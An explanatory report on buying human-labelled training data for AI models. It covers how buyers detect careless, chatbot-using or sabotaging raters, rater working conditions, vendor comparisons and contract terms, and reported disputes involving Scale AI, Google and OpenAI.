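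Even an exact count of dismissals would not show how many raters used chatbots. Suppose a project with 10,000 raters dismissed 300 for using chatbots. If reviewers caught 30% of chatbot users and made no false accusations, there were 1,000 chatbot users. If reviewers wrongly accused 3% of honest raters, there might have been none. To estimate the rate of chatbot use, a buyer would need a random sample of raters and a separate measurement of how often reviewers are right.

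### Raters who choose at random or pick the worst answer

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and described choosing answers at random without paying attention, or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. The account is anonymous and doesn't show that other raters do this, but a buyer can use it to work out which checks would expose such a rater.

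The table assumes that each comparison has two answers and that a careful rater and a researcher each pick the better one 84% of the time. They therefore agree on 73% of comparisons, the same rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another. The careful rater also gets 95% of gold items right and repeats 95% of earlier choices.

| Check | Careful rater | Chooses at random | Always picks the worse answer |
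|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gold items | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Agreement with a researcher | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Agreement with own earlier choice | 95% | 50% | 95% |

Buyers can easily detect raters who choose at random. A buyer who compared about 50 of a rater's labels with a researcher's would have only about a 5% chance of mistaking a careful rater for a random one, or the reverse. Showing raters the same items more than once would detect random choice faster. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding a rater's answers to repeated items, or giving them less weight, when those answers vary wildly.

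The saboteur fails gold items even more clearly but passes the repetition test, because choosing the worse answer takes as much judgment as choosing the better one. A buyer that relied only on repeated items would count this person among its best raters.

Occasional sabotage is much harder to spot. A rater who chooses the worse answer on one item in ten agrees with a researcher as often as a rater who guesses on one item in five, and detecting either reliably takes more than 1,000 expert checks. A saboteur who recognised the gold items could answer them honestly, and one who sabotaged only a single subject could also give the same answers when items were repeated.

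The contractor doubted that the bad choices made much difference, given that hundreds of other people were also rating. Their effect depends on how many people label each item. The majority vote of three careful raters is right about 93% of the time. Replacing one of them with someone who chooses at random lowers this to 84%, and replacing one with a saboteur lowers it to 75%. Ji and colleagues used one rater per answer for the smaller version of BeaverTails, where nobody would have outvoted a bad label, and an average of 3.34 for the larger version. One saboteur among hundreds would affect few items in either version, but the damage would grow if others did the same.

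### How quality controls affect raters

The way buyers organise the work may cause some of the carelessness they try to catch. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, which campaigns on technology and work, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Many respondents received an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a problem.

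A union has an interest in showing poor conditions, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages may not describe all data workers. Still, time pressure could plausibly make labels less accurate. If checking an answer's facts takes ten minutes and the task allows six, a rater may instead judge how convincing the answer sounds. That label looks the same as one based on a careful check, and an inspector with the same time limit will probably make the same mistake.

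Time rules can also conflict, since a rater who exceeds the estimate may seem unproductive and one who finishes very quickly may be suspected of using AI. A minimum time doesn't guarantee care. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where buyers post small tasks. Workers said they often did something else until a task's minimum time had passed.

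Other controls had side effects too. Some buyers accepted only people with the site's "Masters" qualification, which excluded everyone who joined after 2019 because Amazon no longer offered it. Very high pay attracted spammers, and careful workers rushed to finish tasks before the spammers took them all. In contrast, 73% of respondents said bonuses made them try harder, although some trusted only reputable buyers to pay them.

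Workers were especially frustrated when buyers rejected their work without an explanation and didn't pay for it. A rejection can also make it harder for them to get future work, because many buyers accept only people with a high approval rate. For example, a worker with 980 approvals from 1,000 tasks would fall below a 97% requirement if one buyer rejected the next 11, perhaps because the buyer's answer key was wrong.

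Huang and colleagues report that workers avoid buyers who reject a lot of work or communicate poorly. Those buyers may therefore lose careful workers, who have good approval records to protect. Workers who stay have a reason to guess what the buyer wants instead of reporting what they think. On preference tasks, this guessing could raise agreement while making the labels less informative.

OpenAI's reviewers don't tell raters what looked suspicious, so that those who use chatbots can't adapt. But this also makes it hard for an honest rater to correct a mistaken suspicion, and keeps a careless one from learning what to improve. A buyer could keep its detection methods secret and still let an accused rater do a similar task under observation.

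Clearer instructions would avoid some rejections. When asked what would have helped with confusing questions, 69% of the Mechanical Turk workers chose an explanation of the question's purpose, and half chose more context. One complained that buyers often provide only "super basic, obvious examples". Huang and colleagues discarded 59 of their 207 responses as spam or incomplete. They had admitted workers with lower approval rates than buyers usually require, to hear from people whom such filters exclude.

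The survey also casts doubt on comparing ratings across demographic groups, which buyers do to interpret disagreement. About 52% of respondents said they answered questions about age untruthfully, and 42% said the same about gender, often because they considered such questions a breach of privacy. If many raters lied about their age, the real difference in how older and younger raters judge a joke could be much larger than the one a buyer measures. A buyer that found no difference could wrongly dismiss the disagreement as noise.

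## Reports of rejected work and changed vendors

A developer that receives poor work can dismiss the rater, send back the batch or find another vendor. While buying demonstrations for Meta's Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues observed that different vendors and platforms "can result in markedly different downstream model performance". They name no vendor and give no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or whether any vendor's work was bad. Data from two careful vendors could produce noticeably different models if one taught its writers to be brief and the other to be thorough.

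Touvron and colleagues also set aside millions of examples from third-party datasets. They report notably better results from a much smaller number they bought themselves, but again give no figures. In a 2023 commentary, Lambert noted that the paper leaves out how Meta filtered the data to find the strong examples.

### Comparing two vendors

A buyer could measure the difference between two vendors with a fairly simple experiment:

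1. Give both vendors the same guidelines and the same prompts. For preference data, give them the same pairs of answers too.
2. Apply the same cleaning rules to both deliveries, and keep the same number of items from each.
3. Train two copies of one model, each on one vendor's data, with identical settings.
4. Ask people who work for neither vendor to compare the two models' answers to new prompts, without telling them which model wrote which.

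In the last step, if one model would win 54% of comparisons in the long run, the evaluators would have to make about 1,200 comparisons to give the buyer an 80% chance of telling this from a tie. The buyer should also train each model several times, because two training runs on the same data can give somewhat different results.

Even a precise trial result might describe only the raters who took part. Suppose each vendor assigns 20 raters, and raters' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Two vendors with identical workforces would then differ by more than 2.5 points in about a third of such trials. Evaluating more work from the same raters wouldn't help, because the difference between the two groups is real but doesn't predict how the vendors' other raters will do.

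A vendor that knows it is being tested can also assign its best people. The buyer could guard against this by sending both vendors some of the same prompts months later, without announcing a test.

A buyer can also misjudge vendors by comparing them too early. In the BeaverTails project, AIJet's raters agreed with the researchers much more often after the researchers rewrote the task. If the researchers had compared vendors in the first week, they would have blamed AIJet for faults in their own instructions. The comparison would also have favoured any vendor that already knew the researchers' habits.

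The evaluators may share a bias with one vendor's raters. If both like long answers, that vendor will probably win.

Some buyers may not be allowed to run the comparison. Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) prohibits customers from using its services for "benchmarking or competitive analysis" of the company. Avala, which labels sensor data for vehicles and robots, has the same restriction in its *Master Services Agreement* (2026). It isn't clear whether these terms cover a private trial to choose a supplier. Scale AI's public terms don't apply to orders under a separately signed agreement, so a large developer could try to negotiate a contract without the restriction.

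### Buying in batches

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical purchase of preference data. A fairly small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor use the first weeks to calibrate the work, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the buyer hopes to see the data improving its model.

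If all six deliveries were the same size and the buyer discarded the first, the remaining labels would cost 20% more each. The real loss would be smaller because vendors deliver more data later in the contract, so a misunderstanding costs the buyer less if it is discovered in an early batch.

Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of purchased data never reaches a final model, and calls this the cost of doing business. That suggests buyers often pay for data they discard. He also describes vendors that repeatedly failed to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

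Buyers don't always have much bargaining power. Vendors can organise a limited number of skilled raters at once, and according to Lambert they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches to get training teams "hooked". A new customer that rejects a lot of work may therefore struggle to find another vendor that can start soon. It also can't rely on a vendor's client list, since some vendors have listed companies they never worked for.

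Lambert's account draws on experience of buying data but does not name the vendors or count the disputes. It is good evidence that buyers routinely discard early work, though it doesn't show how often they formally reject a batch.

### What contracts let a buyer do

Vendors' public terms give some idea of what happens after a buyer complains, though large developers may well negotiate better ones. The table compares the Scale AI and Avala terms with the *Master Services Agreement* (2021) of Appen, another large labelling company. Appen's agreement is a template available through a British government purchasing site.

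| | Appen | Scale AI | Avala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 5 business days from delivery | 60 days from the payment due date, for disputes over fees | 15 business days from receiving an invoice |
| Promise about the work | Consistent with generally accepted industry standards | None | Professional and consistent with industry standards |
| Remedy for poor work | Appen redoes it, or refunds the fees if it can't | None stated | Avala reworks it, then refunds the fees if the rework fails |
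| Withholding payment | Not allowed | No deductions to offset a claim | Allowed for amounts disputed in good faith |

Under Appen's template, a customer who misses the five-day deadline has accepted the work. Inspecting 360 labels from a batch of 1,000, as in the earlier plan, would take 60 hours at ten minutes per label, which is most of the working week for two people. The customer must then explain in reasonable detail what needs revising, which is easier if the inspectors recorded a reason for each defect.

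A customer also accepts the work by making "productive use" of it, a phrase the template does not define. Training a trial model on a batch is one of the best ways to test it, but a vendor could argue that any training is productive use. A buyer that plans to test data this way can guard against that argument by getting the vendor to agree in writing that trial training doesn't count.

After the five days, the customer still has a 90-day warranty, but it covers only whether Appen worked to industry standards. The warranty helps if the raters submitted gibberish, but it would be much harder to use against a batch in which competent raters consistently preferred long answers, since other vendors' raters might have done the same.

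Scale AI's public terms offer less protection. The company does not promise accurate output, and it excludes liability for losses from inaccurate data. For Scale Rapid, an on-demand labeling service, Scale AI's *[Legacy] Scale Product Terms* (2023) stated that the company "cannot control the quality of Output for Tasks". Scale AI's *Scale Product Terms* (2025) no longer contain that clause. These disclaimers limit what a customer can claim, but they are not evidence of how carefully Scale AI works. A buyer that wants the right to reject work therefore needs to include it in the order form, which overrides the general terms.

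A contract should define the acceptance test before work starts: the sample size, the number of defects that will fail a batch, who judges doubtful cases, and how many rounds of rework the vendor must do. Without these terms, the two sides could agree that a batch has 30 disputed labels and still disagree about whether it has failed. Avala leaves the details of rework to each project's statement of work.

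### Who pays for a rejected batch

Suppose a vendor charges $80,000 for a batch and pays its raters $50,000 to produce it, leaving $30,000. If it must redo the whole batch at its own expense, it loses $20,000 instead, so it has a strong reason to check the work before delivery. If the contract gives the buyer no remedy, the vendor keeps its $30,000, and a buyer that orders a replacement at the same price pays $160,000 for one usable batch.

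The vendor can also pass the cost on to raters. Claru's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* makes payment depend on acceptance of the work. If a vendor with such terms paid raters only for the second version of the batch, it would keep its $30,000 and the raters would have done the first version for nothing. With its own money protected, the vendor would have less reason to screen raters carefully or to question confusing instructions. Leaving raters unpaid would be especially unfair when the buyer caused the problem, as the BeaverTails researchers partly did.

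A buyer who rejects a batch loses time, whoever pays for the labels. Lambert reports that buyers must reserve raters weeks in advance for subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a vendor may not be able to redo a batch immediately. Preference data also goes out of date. Touvron and colleagues found that a reward model can quickly become less accurate as the assistant improves, because it was not trained on answers like the new ones. If rework takes three weeks, the corrected labels may describe answers that the current model would no longer give.

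A team facing a deadline is therefore tempted to accept a mediocre batch, which can be the right decision if the errors are random. By the formula from the experiments on reversed labels, 10,000 comparisons with 10% of labels reversed are about as useful as 6,400 clean ones for settling close calls. A team might reasonably prefer to have that batch today than wait a month for 10,000 clean comparisons.

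But if the errors all favour one kind of answer, the batch could make the model worse, and the team may have no time to check for this. A buyer can reduce the pressure by ordering early, keeping some budget for a replacement, and letting someone outside the training team decide whether a batch passes.

Lambert describes a worse position for inexperienced buyers, who may reach the last weeks of a contract without having improved their model and still have to collect comparisons of answers from models they don't trust. Even if the raters did everything right, the data would be of little use. Demonstrations don't depend on the current model's answers, so a buyer can more easily wait for a vendor to redo them.

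### Why rejections rarely become public

Under Scale AI's public terms, the agreement and its order forms are confidential, and most disputes go to private arbitration if the parties can't settle them informally first. If other vendors use similar terms, many disputes over data quality will leave no public record. The cases that reach the press are more likely to involve leaked documents or a large business deal, and may not be typical.

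BeaverTails reports the clearest published case of rejected work. The researchers turned down early batches from their vendor, AIJet, but kept the company on while its work improved. The acceptance test was therefore useful even without a change of vendor.

*Surge* (2020) is an older account, a blog post promoting the labelling vendor Surge AI. In it, the company's founder describes years of trouble getting labels at Google, Facebook and Twitter. The founder's teams would wait three months for an outside company to label 10,000 rows of text, then find that half the labels were "complete spam". The founder was selling an alternative, and the labels were for earlier language software rather than chatbots. Still, the account shows why weekly batches help. A random sample of 20 rows would almost certainly have exposed a problem that large, and with weekly deliveries the team could have found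 it in the first batch of about 770 rows.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed allegations about a large developer's data concern work that Scale AI did for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents and interviewed former contractors, and Landymore summarises its findings in the Futurism article *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. A programme called Bulba Experts was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI systems, but it received large amounts of "spam", which the documents described as gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT models.

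A former manager who reviewed raters' work said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also recalled that the team assigning raters had sent 800 spammers into one group at once. Some spammers were paid before anyone caught them, and some disguised their location to return after being removed. Scale AI's memos told staff to exclude people from certain countries, including Egypt and Kenya, which would have shut out honest raters there too.

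Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies. The company said the documents showed "clear safeguards" that detected and removed spam before anything reached customers.

Both accounts could be largely true, because the contractors saw what raters submitted, while Scale AI was defending what it delivered. If 20% of submissions were spam and reviewers removed 90% of the spam and no good work, spam would make up about 2.4% of the delivery. If they removed only half of the spam, it would make up about 11%. Google could have told these cases apart by inspecting a few hundred random items, but Landymore's article doesn't describe any checks by Google. The case is therefore evidence of weak quality control at the vendor, not of acceptance testing by Google.

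Google spent about $150 million with Scale AI in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report republished by Ada Derana as *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). This spending doesn't suggest that Google had given up on the data. Google may not have known about the spam, or it may have found the delivered work acceptable.

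### Why Google and OpenAI left Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google planned to stop using Scale AI. Customers often gave Scale AI confidential data and prototype products, and Meta's competitors feared that Meta could learn their plans. Google held talks with several other vendors that week.

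The timing strongly suggests that ownership was the main reason for Google's sudden move, since the quality of Scale AI's work is unlikely to have changed in a week. But three of the sources said Google had already been trying to spread its work among more vendors for over a year. They didn't say why. Google may have been unhappy with some of the data, or wanted to depend less on one supplier. Google declined to comment. Scale AI wouldn't discuss Google, but said its business remained strong and it was committed to protecting customers' data.

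OpenAI had begun winding down its use of Scale AI before Meta's investment, according to a spokesperson cited in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). Over the previous six to 12 months, OpenAI had decided that it needed more expertise than Scale AI could provide, as it built models that reason and carry out tasks. A person familiar with the matter said that OpenAI increasingly relied on newer vendors such as Mercor. Scale AI declined to comment.

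Because its rival Meta had just bought into Scale AI, OpenAI had a reason to say that it was already leaving the supplier. But Ada Derana's report, published several days before Metz's, also cites sources who said that OpenAI had pulled back months earlier. Just after the Meta deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer had indicated that the company would keep working with Scale AI. OpenAI may have planned to buy less and then decided to stop altogether. If so, the deal could have made it stop sooner.

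OpenAI's need for different expertise also doesn't show that it found defects in the vendor's work. A vendor could label everyday conversations accurately and still have too few people who can judge a proof in advanced mathematics. OpenAI's spokesperson gave no error rates and described no failed batches, so this looks more like a change in OpenAI's needs than a rejection of earlier work.

Customers also had reason to worry about security. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays a Business Insider report that Scale AI had left clients' files and contractors' details in publicly accessible Google Docs. Some spreadsheets labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and others named people whom the company had "mistakenly banned". The spreadsheets show that Scale AI was sorting its raters by quality, but not how accurately. Scale AI said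 it was investigating. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond. A developer could leave a vendor over a leak like this even if it was satisfied with the labels.

Price may also matter, since a single expert annotation could cost as much as $100. At that price, a batch of 1,000 would cost $100,000, and having experts check 360 of the items at the same rate would add $36,000. But no source in these reports said that Google or OpenAI left because of cost.

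A buyer that changes vendors for security or strategic reasons still has to test the new one, which may be under strain at the time. Handshake, a competitor of Scale AI, told Reuters that its demand had "tripled overnight" after the Meta deal. Handshake had a commercial interest in reporting high demand, but a vendor growing that quickly would have to find, test and train many new raters at once. Even a vendor with an excellent record could send worse work for a while, to existing customers as well as new ones.

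Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that many AI labs now wanted to employ labellers directly to keep their data secure. That would remove the dispute over who pays for a rejected batch, but labs would still need to inspect the work. Surge's founder, who complained about spam from outside companies, recalled in the same post that in-house labellers at large technology companies were slow and often did poor work too.
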